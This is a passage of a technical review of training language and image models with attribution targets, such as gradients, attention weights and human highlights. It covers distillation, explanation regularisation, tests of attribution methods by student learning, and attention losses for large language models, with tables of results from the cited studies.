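Suppose the teacher's scores for four words are 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 1.2, and an untrained student's are 0.03, 0.04, 0 and 0.12. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length turns both into 0.23, 0.31, 0 and 0.92, so the loss is zero. Without this normalisation, the distance between them would be 1.17, although the two models rank the words identically. Wu and colleagues normalise the scores because teacher and student can differ greatly in scale early in training, which could trap the student in a poor solution. They also match the attributions for every possible label, not only the correct one.

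On GLUE, a collection of language tests, their 66-million-parameter student averaged 79.6, compared with 78.6 for ordinary distillation and 81.4 for the teacher. More than half of the total gain came from one test, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Training took 1.2 to 3 times as long as ordinary distillation, in line with the rough count above.

Attention weights avoid the second derivative because the forward run already produces them. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the e-SNLI explanations as targets for BERT's last layer. In BERT, a special token at the start of the text gathers information for the final classification. They supervised the attention from this token to the words:

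> L = L_answer + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

Here h runs over the H supervised heads, and d gives equal weight to each important word and zero to the rest. One way to find the important words is to pick those in the two sentences that also appear in the written explanation. If an annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while it swims, the important words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

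Attention heads can have different roles, so forcing all of them into the same pattern could destroy something useful. Stacey and colleagues therefore supervised each head alone and ranked the heads by how much this helped. They then tried supervising different numbers of the top-ranked heads together, and settled on three for BERT.

### When explanations add information

An explanation can help only if it contains something the model lacks, whatever the training target. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) examined this with written explanations. In its experiments, the model retrieved explanations of earlier examples and used them as extra input. The paper treats a penalty on attributions as a prior, meaning a preference for some parameter settings over others, but did not test such a penalty.

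The first experiments used an artificial task. The model received a row of integers and had to decide whether one integer occurred more often than another. An index number at the start determined which integers to count, and the explanation listed them. With 500 different index numbers and 5,000 training examples, retrieving explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to over 98%. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations gave only 87%.

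On three real datasets, retrieval made no significant difference. With the full e-SNLI data, for instance, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six conditions fails on such data:

- The model can infer useful information more easily with the explanation than from the input alone.
- An easily computed feature links each new example to the right explanations.
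- Explanations of some examples help with others.
- The model knows, or can learn, how to interpret the explanations.
- The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts to learn.
- The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

The last two conditions apply only to retrieval. An attribution penalty also removes the need for the model to interpret a highlight, because the developer has written the highlight's meaning into the loss. This matters when two features are perfectly correlated in the training data, as the grey squares and the digits were. In that situation, text naming the right integers did not get Hase and Bansal's model to use them, but the penalty used by Ross and colleagues did shift their network away from the squares.

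The first condition still applies. A pretrained model has probably already learned that "dull" is negative, so highlighting it may add little. A highlight is more informative when it rules out a shortcut that also fits the labels.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar data

If the main benefit is to remove shortcuts, it should appear on data where the shortcuts no longer work. Joshi and colleagues tested this with BigBird, a transformer of about BERT's size that can handle long texts. They trained it on short film reviews from the SST dataset, then tested it on product, restaurant and long film reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. These runs used mean absolute error as the distance.

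| Trained on | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient × input, highlights | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Gradient × input, word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, highlights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |

Accuracy hardly changed on SST and rose by one to six points on the other datasets. Training on word lists worked as well as training on highlights for these datasets, but worse for sets of artificial sentences that test specific skills such as handling negation. On those sets, only one of the models trained on word lists beat the model trained on labels alone.

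Three runs are too few to establish gains of this size. On the long film reviews, the label-only model's scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is larger than the improvement. Some other findings also look like noise. With one method of choosing examples, highlighting 5% of the training data worked as well as highlighting all of it, but highlighting 15% or 50% worked worse.

Joshi and colleagues also timed paid annotators, who needed 141 seconds to label a sentence and 110 seconds to highlight words for a known label. They estimate that 30 minutes of highlighting helps about as much as 24 hours of labelling. By that estimate, 16 highlighted sentences would help about as much as 600 or more labelled ones, which is hard to believe. The extra labels may have helped unusually little at first because they came from different annotators than the original labels. With 48 hours of work,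 labels did better than highlights on a set of film reviews that researchers had edited to reverse their meaning.

Stacey and colleagues provide firmer evidence from 25 runs on more than half a million sentence pairs. They trained BERT models on SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI annotates. MNLI contains the same kind of task in other styles of writing, and HANS contains sentences designed to defeat common shortcuts. The scores are percentages.

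| Test | Labels only | With attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 |

The gains are small but consistent, except on ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool models. They are largest where shortcuts fail. Joshi and colleagues reported that gradient targets raised the MNLI score from 46.2 to 55.3, but their label-only model started 26 points below this one. The two studies use different measures, but a gap that large suggests much of their nine-point gain came from a weak starting point.

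Better models may also need highlights less. With DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, attention supervision raised accuracy on SNLI from 92.59% to 92.69%.

### Does the model rely on the highlighted words?

These studies attribute the gains to the model relying more on the right words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested that assumption in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. A model trained to produce attribution scores that look right under one method might reduce the loss without changing which words it relies on. If so, other attribution methods should show no improvement.

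They trained BigBird on SST 15 times for each setting, using three kinds of attribution as the training target: attention in the top layer, attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, and gradient × input. They then examined the models with methods not used in training, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. The agreement scores below are the chance, in percent, that a highlighted word outscores one that isn't highlighted, so 50 is no better than guessing. The other columns are F1 scores, a measure similar to accuracy.

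| Training | SST | Yelp | Long film reviews | Agreement, trained method | Agreement, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 94.4 | 91.0 | – | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 94.3 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 |
| Attention rollout | 94.1 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Gradient × input | 94.1 | 94.7 | 91.1 | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 94.5 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 |
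| Attention rollout, forced | 91.1 | 92.4 | 89.6 | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 |
| Gradient × input, forced | 91.6 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 |

With the usual combined loss, training on top-layer attention more than doubled that method's agreement with the highlights, but agreement measured with DecompX barely changed. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that only the top layer had changed. The network could keep using other words in the lower layers, which the loss did not constrain. Changing only the top layer is less likely to raise the scores of the two methods that cover the whole network, and training on those methods barely improved even their own scores.

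Ferreira and colleagues then forced the issue. They minimised the answer loss on condition that the explanation loss stay close to the lowest value it could reach:

> minimise L_answer subject to L_explanation ≤ b

When training used rollout or gradient × input, the other attribution methods also gave the highlighted words more weight, so the models probably did rely more on those words. Their accuracy fell on both SST and unfamiliar reviews. Across individual models, agreement with the highlights did not predict how well a model classified unfamiliar reviews.

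The ordinary combined loss still raised average scores on unfamiliar data, mainly because fewer runs turned out badly. The gains were much smaller than those Joshi and colleagues reported. With gradient × input, the improvement on Yelp shrank from 2.5 points to 0.3 because the label-only model did better in the larger experiment. The model trained with the penalty scored about the same in both studies.

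One possible explanation is that any extra constraint on attention steadies training. An experiment by Stacey and colleagues from before the critique counts against this, at least for sentence pairs. They shuffled the target weights within each sentence, which kept the constraint but removed the information about which words mattered. Accuracy fell on both SNLI and MNLI, and the SNLI figure of 89.5% was below that of the label-only model. The choice of words therefore contributed to their gains, but it may not have made the answer depend more on those words, because Stacey and colleagues also supervised only the last layer.

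The forced experiments show only that near-maximal agreement with the highlights does harm. A moderate change in what the model relies on could still help. A highlight marks what a person considers sufficient for a label, but a model may need the surrounding words to interpret it. In "not at all dull", a model that relied on "dull" alone would get the label wrong. Ferreira and colleagues tested one model on one task, so results may differ for other models and tasks.

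### Image models since 2025

Recent work on images has tried to avoid two problems with gradient targets: they require extra computation, and they may not reflect what the model relies on. *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (Hernandez, Chang and Nordling, 2025) computes the teacher's attributions once, before training, and blends these maps into some of the student's training images, brightening the pixels that influenced the teacher's output. The loss doesn't include attributions, so training needs no second derivative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a student about a quarter of its teacher's size scored 92.6%, compared with 91.5% for the same network trained without a teacher. That comparison includes the benefit of ordinary distillation, so the maps can account for only part of the 1.1-point gain.

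Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, share the central worry of Ferreira and colleagues and argue that two gradient maps can agree even when the model bases its two predictions on different evidence. Their method, which needs no human highlights, replaces the gradient with a search. It adds regions of an image one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the model's prediction, until the chosen regions alone are enough for that prediction. It then flips the image, and the loss requires each region in the mirrored sequence to outrank the remaining candidates.

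With a vision transformer on 100 classes of photographs, the measured stability of attributions under such changes rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. Scores on tests that reveal or delete the most important regions also improved by more than half, but these tests resemble the quantity that the search optimises. Even large changes in attributions brought only small gains in accuracy. On the full set of 1,000 classes, accuracy rose on transformed images by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, and fell on normal images by up to 0.30.

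### Obstacles in large language models

The experiments with gradient targets on text used models of roughly BERT's size, about a hundred million parameters, and none used a language model with billions. At that larger scale, a developer already has to divide the parameters and intermediate values among many processors, and differentiating twice adds to both computation and memory. Integrated gradients would multiply the computation again by the number of points on the line. Just measuring attributions with DecompX and another detailed method took too long or ran out of memory on long film reviews, even with batches of two. Wu and colleagues point out that a teacher's gradients are also unavailable if its owner keeps the parameters private.

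Long outputs require much more computation. With one backward run per output token, a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens needs 5,000 runs, not counting any second derivatives. Each token can also depend on every earlier one, which makes about 12.5 million pairs within the trace alone. A developer could instead add up the log probabilities of all the tokens and take a single gradient, but the scores would then show only which words of the question influenced the response as a whole, not which step used them.

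Developers also have to decide which attribution method to trust. On the same label-only models, Ferreira and colleagues found agreement with the SST highlights of 27.9% for attention rollout, 35.6% for top-layer attention, 50.7% for gradient × input and 59.0% for ALTI, another method that follows information through the layers. On long film reviews, top-layer attention did better than gradient × input, at 70.0% against 58.1%. Training on attributions from methods that differ this much would push a model towards different things. One way to choose between the methods is to compare how much their scores help a student model.

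Human highlights are scarce, and most cover short texts with a single label. At 110 seconds per example, highlighting a dataset the size of e-SNLI would take about 17,000 hours. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the important words in two of three training sets. It then used these highlights to train a small separate network to turn a frozen BERT's attention into explanations, so BERT itself did not learn from them. For the test sets, human annotators agreed well about which words expressed sentiment, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They agreed less about which words made a sentence ungrammatical (0.64) or a post hateful (0.46). Using a teacher model's attributions, as AD-KD did, would remove the need for annotators, but the developer would then have to compute gradients for the teacher as well.

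## Testing attribution methods by how much they help a student

A developer who takes attributions from a teacher model still has to choose a method, and different methods give different results. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model to classify film reviews and, with each of seven methods, selected the 10% of words it ranked as most important to the model's predictions. All but one of the 21 pairs of methods shared 11% to 30% of their selected words, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

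To choose between attribution methods, Pruthi and colleagues start from the idea that an explanation of a teacher's past decisions should help someone predict its next ones. Their example is an applicant who studies earlier applications to a university and their outcomes. The admissions committee's reasons should help the applicant work out the criteria, but a remark that there were too many applications would not.

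### Explanations in training but not in the test

The teacher first labels a set of texts with its own predictions, right or wrong. One student trains on the texts and these labels. A second, identical student also receives the words that an attribution method picked for each training text. Both then try to predict the teacher's labels for new texts, without any explanations. The value of the method is the difference in how often they agree with the teacher:

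> A(S) = share of new texts x for which f_S(x) = f_T(x)
>
> teaching value = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without)

The true labels play no part, so if the teacher misreads an ironic review, a good student should misread it too.

The student should not see explanations during the test because they can give away the answer. Suppose a method marks the first few words of a review when the teacher's label is positive and the next few when it is negative. A student that sees the marks can infer the label from their position without learning anything about the teacher. Explanations written in good faith can also reveal the label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that a model could recover the label from the human explanation alone for about 85% of CoS-E examples and 97% of e-SNLI examples.

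The test still has a loophole, because a list of all the teacher's parameters would be a perfect explanation for a student with the same architecture. Pruthi and colleagues therefore limited each explanation to a fixed share of the text's words and tried several kinds of student. The students learned from these words either through a loss that pulled their attention towards them or by predicting, as a second task, which words the method had picked.

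### Which methods taught best

The table shows percentage agreement with the teacher for a BERT student and a recurrent network without attention. LIME randomly removes words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the teacher's responses. Layer conductance is related to integrated gradients and scores the neurons of one layer.

| Words picked by | BERT, attention loss, 1,000 texts | BERT, second task, 8,000 texts | Recurrent, second task, 4,000 texts | Recurrent, second task, 8,000 texts |
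|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 91.5 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Chance | 90.6 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Position code for the label | 82.8 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

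Attention ranked first for the BERT students, followed by integrated gradients. This ranking might only reflect an attention loss favouring attention targets, but the recurrent network also learned well from those targets.

That network's results also show why it isn't enough to compare against a student trained without explanations. With 4,000 texts, randomly picked words raised its agreement by 4.7 points and the position code raised it by 6.3, nearly as much as attention did. Much of the gain must have come from having a second task, whatever its content. With 8,000 texts, attention was clearly ahead of both.

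The ranking of methods hardly changed with the students' training settings (average rank correlation 0.95) but changed more with the type of student and loss (0.52). Explanations helped less as the training data grew. In a question-answering experiment, they added 7.9 points with 250 examples and nothing with 16,000.

The explanations did not measurably help people predict the model's output. Thirty crowdworkers read 40 reviews with the model's predictions and highlighted words, then guessed its predictions for 20 more. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random highlights, and these differences could be due to chance.

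### Optimising the explanation for the student

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, went further and adjusted the explanation itself until students learned more from it. Their explainer mixes the teacher's attention heads. If s_h holds head h's average raw score for each word, the explanation is

> e = softmax( Σ_h λ_h s_h ), with λ_h ≥ 0 and Σ_h λ_h = 1

The weights λ are what the explainer learns. At each step, the student's parameters θ move to reduce a loss that combines disagreement with the teacher's predictions, L_sim, and the distance between the two models' explanations. The program then computes how a small change in λ would have affected the updated student's L_sim on other examples, where it gets no explanation:

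> θ′ = θ − η ∂L_student/∂θ
>
> ∂L_sim(θ′)/∂λ = −η · ∂L_sim/∂θ′ · ∂²L_student/(∂θ ∂λ)

The second derivative appears because λ affects the result only through the student's gradient step. The teacher never changes.

On film reviews, students trained on 500 examples without explanations matched the predictions of a teacher with 48 attention heads 81.7% of the time. Explanations from a plain average of all the heads raised this to 83.0%, and the learned mixture raised it to 91.5%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. In image classification, the learned mixture beat the plain average by 0.6 points with 2,250 training images and by almost nothing with 9,000. In predicting quality scores for translations, the length of the gradient helped students slightly more than the learned mixture did at the largest data size.

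Only a few attention heads were useful for teaching the student. The method used to normalise λ can set a head's weight to exactly zero, and it did so for most heads. The remaining heads were in different layers depending on the task, with opposite patterns for images and translation scores, so a developer cannot safely pick a layer in advance. Leaving heads out improved the student's results. On the translation scores, with 4,200 examples, the student's predictions had a correlation of 0.863 with the teacher's when most weights were zero. The correlation fell to 0.744 when softmax kept every head, which was lower than the 0.772 without any explanation.

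The learned explanations also looked more like human ones. On film reviews, they scored a word that people had highlighted above one that people had not 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the plain average of heads. The best single head reached 75%, but finding it required the human highlights. These results are evidence that the explanations are plausible, and Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulation alone.

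Two features of the set-up favour the learned mixture. It uses teacher predictions on extra examples, although this information can reach the student only through the mixture's 48 weights. The students' own explanations also always came from attention, so students given gradient targets had to match explanations calculated in a different way.

### Attribution maps in machine translation

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that write text. An attribution map for a source sentence and its translation has a row for each source token and a column for each target token. Each cell estimates how much that source token contributed to that target token.

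The maps came from two kinds of teacher, Marian-MT and mBART. Marian-MT models have about 74 million parameters each and translate one language pair, while mBART is a multilingual model with 610 million parameters. The student had the Marian-MT architecture and started untrained, so it was the same size as the Marian-MT models and smaller than mBART. It trained on 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair (German, French and Arabic into English).

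The researchers didn't add a loss term. They scaled each column of the map to run from 0 to 1 and inserted the result, E, directly into the student's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. There it altered the raw attention scores A = QKᵀ/√d_k before the softmax, in one of four ways:

- **Addition:** A + E
- **Multiplication:** A × E, cell by cell
- **Averaging:** (A + E) / 2
- **Replacement:** E alone

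Multiplication usually worked best and averaging worst. Averaging is the same as addition with a softmax temperature of 2, so it halves the map's influence.

Of the eight attribution methods, Value Zeroing is the one that measures an intervention. It sets the value vector of token j to zero, recomputes the representation x_i at position i, and scores the change:

> C_ij = 1 − cos( x_i without the value of j, x_i )

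Layer Gradient × Activation applies gradient × input to a hidden layer, here the encoder's last. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP compare the input with reference inputs. The table shows BLEU scores for multiplication. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Method | Marian-MT, German | French | Arabic | mBART, German | French | Arabic |
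|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Layer Gradient × Activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Gradient length | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
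| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

The same three methods lead in every column of the table. Attention is less dependable than it looks there, because mBART's heads put most of their weight on the last source token. With German and mBART, attention maps helped the student only under multiplication. Under the other three operations, the student did slightly worse than with no map.

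Part of the ranking may reflect which layers the scores came from. Gradient × input and Layer Gradient × Activation use the same formula, but the first applies it to the input layer and the second to the last encoder layer. That difference alone changes the German result by about four points. The attention and Value Zeroing maps average over all layers.

### What the maps give away

The student receives the map during testing as well as training, and the teacher computed that map from the translation the student has to produce. The number of columns shows the translation's length, and sharp scores show the order in which the source words are translated. In one of the paper's examples, the German sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" has the reference translation "I thought that would be the end of it". The student without a map wrote "I thought it was finished", a sound translation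 with a BLEU score of 10. A Value Zeroing map moved the student towards the wording of the reference, and it wrote "I thought this might be the end of it", which scored 58.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting. The map is computed from the reference translation, which wouldn't be available in real use. They use the BLEU scores to compare the quality of explanations from different methods, and don't treat them as ordinary test results or claim to have built a better translator.

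But leakage can affect the ranking too. A method could rank higher because its maps encode more about the reference, whether or not they describe what the teacher relied on. The researchers tested random maps and nearly diagonal ones, and both lowered BLEU by about 2 to 4 points. These controls show that the gains require meaningful maps, but they can't measure leakage because neither kind of map contains the reference's wording or word order. A stronger control would use a dictionary program to match source words to words in the reference. The resulting map would leak much of the same information but contain none about the teacher.

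The maps' success in the encoder also points to leakage. It is surprising because the encoder compares source tokens only with one another. A map from source to target belongs most naturally in the cross-attention, which the student uses to consult the source sentence as it writes. Yet maps inserted there rarely helped, and replacing the cross-attention with the teacher's attention map cut the Arabic score from 40.7 to 13.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's own words stop lining up with the map's columns, which are fixed for the reference translation. They suggest that maps help in the encoder because it makes information about the coming translation available to the whole sentence at once.

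A second experiment comes closer to testing simulation. The student had to reproduce the Marian-MT teacher's own translation instead of a human one, with maps computed from that translation. Without maps, BLEU was already 54.6, 53.4 and 59.5 for the three languages, and the best maps raised it to 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8. The methods ranked in much the same order as before. Like the work of Pruthi and colleagues, this experiment measures agreement with the teacher, but the map still comes from the text that the student has to predict.

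### Maps that a transformer can reproduce

To explain why some maps help more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate small transformer, the Attributor, to predict each method's maps from the source and target sentences. For every target token, they compared the top three source tokens in the real map with those in the Attributor's prediction. Methods with more overlap helped the translation student more, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 for Marian-MT's maps of human translations. The KL divergence between whole maps predicted the student's score poorly. They concluded that the student benefits from maps it can imitate.

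Each of these correlations is based on only eight methods, and differences in how concentrated the maps are could explain them. The best maps were also the most concentrated, and a map that clearly links each target word to a few source words should be easier both to predict and to use. Maps that are easy to predict don't always help the student most, though. The Attributor was most accurate on mBART's attention maps, where the last token nearly always scores highest, but Value Zeroing maps helped the student more.

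### Why teaching value differs from faithfulness

Teaching value depends on the student, the training method and the amount of data, whereas faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the teacher. A faithful record of a complicated computation could teach a student little because the student can't reproduce the computation. A faithful explanation can also be too obvious to help. If a teacher labels every review containing "film" as negative, highlighting "film" is faithful, but a student with enough examples will learn the rule without the highlighting. An explanation can also teach a student well while misdescribing the teacher, as with the memorised answer to the pens problem.

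LIME ranked first on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests that Pruthi and colleagues ran, yet its explanations helped the BERT students little. Those tests delete words, as LIME does, so they may favor it. Across all methods, the rank correlation between teaching value and deletion-test scores was 0.39.

Using a large language model as the student adds another problem, since it may already know the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without any examples of the classifier's behaviour, and explanations changed their predictions little. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral codes, the most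 useful explanation merely revealed which class each code stood for.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions, and finds a benefit for every model tested. But this benefit depends on how predictable the model is without the explanation. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to behave more as its explanations described raised the accuracy of predictions made without the explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%. This left less room for the explanations to improve predictions, which lowered their score.

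An explanation can also help by clarifying the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their answer to the first. Naming the most influential word changed accuracy by at most about a point, while quoting the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points and a reasoning trace added 18 to 24. One Llama model's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2, so only about a quarter of the gain seems specific to the model that wrote them.

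## Using attention weights as a training target in large language models

Student models learned well from attention weights in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, and attention weights were among the three best sources of maps in the translation study. But researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's answers at all.

### Is attention an explanation?

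Jain and Wallace started the argument with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), a study of text classifiers. They found that attention weights often did not match other measures of importance, such as gradients. In many cases they could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output, which makes it hard to see why either set should count as the reason for that output.

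This can happen in the pens problem. When the model continues "12 × 6 = 72. 72 − 20 =", an attention head can read 72 from either of two positions. If both positions have the same value vector v, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 contribute 0.8v to the head's output, and so do weights of 0.4 and 0.4.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the term. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately from the rest of the model, when a fair test should involve the whole model. So they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. They then gave a simpler model each set of weights as a fixed guide to which words mattered. The simpler model did worse with the altered weights than with the original ones, which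 suggests that the original patterns contained information about the task.

Both papers studied small recurrent networks with one layer of attention. A large transformer has hundreds of heads, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, showed that much depends on which heads one consults. Their method scores each part s of the input as

> score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh · a_lh(s)

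Here a_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to s while the model writes its output, and θ_lh is a learned number that sets how much to rely on that head. To learn these numbers, the researchers hid random parts of the input, recorded how the probability of the output changed, and fitted θ so that the scores predicted those changes. This took about 64,000 forward passes per model, but attributing a new output then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

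The learned scores predicted the effect of hiding text better than gradients did, and they matched a much slower method that fits a new linear model to every example. A plain average over all attention heads did badly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. The learned scores also worked on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model, where they traced final answers back to sentences in the reasoning.

So attention can support faithful attributions, at least if "faithful" means predicting what happens when text is removed. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed the deletion experiments to find out which heads to trust, because they could not have worked this out from the weights alone.

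### Why a target need not be faithful

Attention weights are part of a model's computation, unlike a written rationale or a gradient score, so training that changes them also changes what information a head passes on. Training a student to match its teacher's attention weights can therefore help even if the teacher's answer hardly depended on those weights.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, write out what an attention loss adds. Let a be the attention weights, h what they contribute to the model's internal state, z the output scores and R a penalty on the attention pattern. The gradient with respect to the weights is

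> ∇_a L = (∂h/∂a)ᵀ (∂z/∂h)ᵀ ∇_z L_answer + λ ∇_a R(a)

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which changes attention to the extent that doing so improves the output. The second term pushes attention directly toward a target pattern, whether or not that pattern is good.

Two methods for compressing BERT used attention in this way in 2020. TinyBERT trained a small model to reproduce a larger one's attention matrices and internal vectors at several layers. MiniLM matched only the last layer's attention and the similarities between its value vectors. The goal was for the small model to process text as the larger one did, so it didn't matter whether the attention patterns explained individual answers. Both models also received the same text, so their attention weights covered the same positions.

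Later work trained BERT's attention to match human highlights. The methods described below, for larger models, get their targets from language models, gradients, rewards or the model's own attention.

### A minimum share for the relevant words

In *CAT*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a minimum level of attention instead of a full target pattern. In their method, Causal Attention Tuning, people write a few examples showing which words determine which later words. A language model then annotates the rest of the training data in the same way. For the pens problem, it might record that 52 depends on 72 and 20.

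The training program averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. At each position i that has annotated causes, it computes the average weight on those causes, C_i, and the average weight on all other earlier tokens, N_i. The loss is

> L = L_next-token + γ Σ_i max(0, α − C_i / N_i)

Suppose the model is about to write 52 and there are 20 earlier tokens. It gives the token 72 a weight of 0.01 and the token 20 a weight of 0.02, so C is 0.015. The other 18 tokens share 0.97, so N is about 0.054 and the ratio is 0.28. If α is 0.3, the penalty is about 0.02, and it disappears once the ratio reaches 0.3. One set of experiments used values of α from 0.05 to 0.3, so the relevant tokens could avoid the penalty even if they got less attention on average than the other tokens. Such low values are understandable because transformers put a lot of attention on tokens with no useful meaning,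 which raises N. The factor γ shrinks with every pass through the data.

Han and colleagues tested the method on a task they built with a known shortcut. The model has to predict a person's cancer risk from a list of attributes. Weight is a real cause of risk in this artificial world, and clothing size is the shortcut because it rises in proportion to weight in the training data. One test set keeps this link and another breaks it. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA.

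| Training data | Link kept, ordinary training | Link kept, with attention loss | Link broken, ordinary training | Link broken, with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90.5 | 94.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Medium | 93.3 | 93.5 | 64.5 | 90.5 |
| Large | 96.0 | 96.8 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| Harder version | 57.8 | 61.4 | 49.6 | 58.5 |

The paper's headline 26-point gain came with the medium dataset, where the ordinary training run looks unlucky, because ordinary training did much better with both less data and more. With the small and large datasets, the gains are one to three points. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 25.4% to 55.9% on the harder version when training updated all its parameters, but only from 38.7% to 46.1% with LoRA. The attention loss seems to help most where ordinary training has learned to rely on the shortcut, much as the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues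 did with their grey squares.

Improvements were smaller on real tasks. The average gain across arithmetic and science questions was 1.6 points, and the same Llama model went from 65.7% to 66.6% on GSM8K. Raising α improved accuracy up to a point, then reduced it. Han and colleagues suggest that setting α too high disrupts the attention patterns the model learned in pretraining.

### Removing the distracting words instead

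Another way to change what a model attends to is to edit its training examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, look for words that mislead a student but not its teacher. They start with problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For each token i, they compute the size of the loss gradient in both models, rescale each model's values to run from 0 to 1, and subtract:

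> Δ_i = g_i(teacher) − g_i(student)

If the pens question mentions that the shop opened 8 years ago, the 8 might score 0.05 in the teacher and 0.90 in the student, a difference of −0.85. A strongly negative difference marks a token as possibly distracting, but it counts as distracting only if both models answer correctly after it is removed.

The program then removes one run of distracting tokens at a time, because deleting them all at once tends to wreck the sentence. The student learns from the original question X and from the pruned one, X∖A:

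> L = λ KL( p_T(y | X) ‖ p_S(y | X) ) + (1 − λ) KL( p_T(y | X∖A) ‖ p_S(y | X∖A) )

Guo and colleagues call this causal attention distillation, but both loss terms compare the models' output probabilities, not their attention weights. The method uses the gradients only to select the data, so training needs no second derivatives and works with any fast implementation of attention.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics tests. The teachers had 70 or 72 billion parameters.

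| Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Pruned questions | Pruned questions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 25.0 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44.3 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen mathematics model, 1.5 billion | 42.9 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

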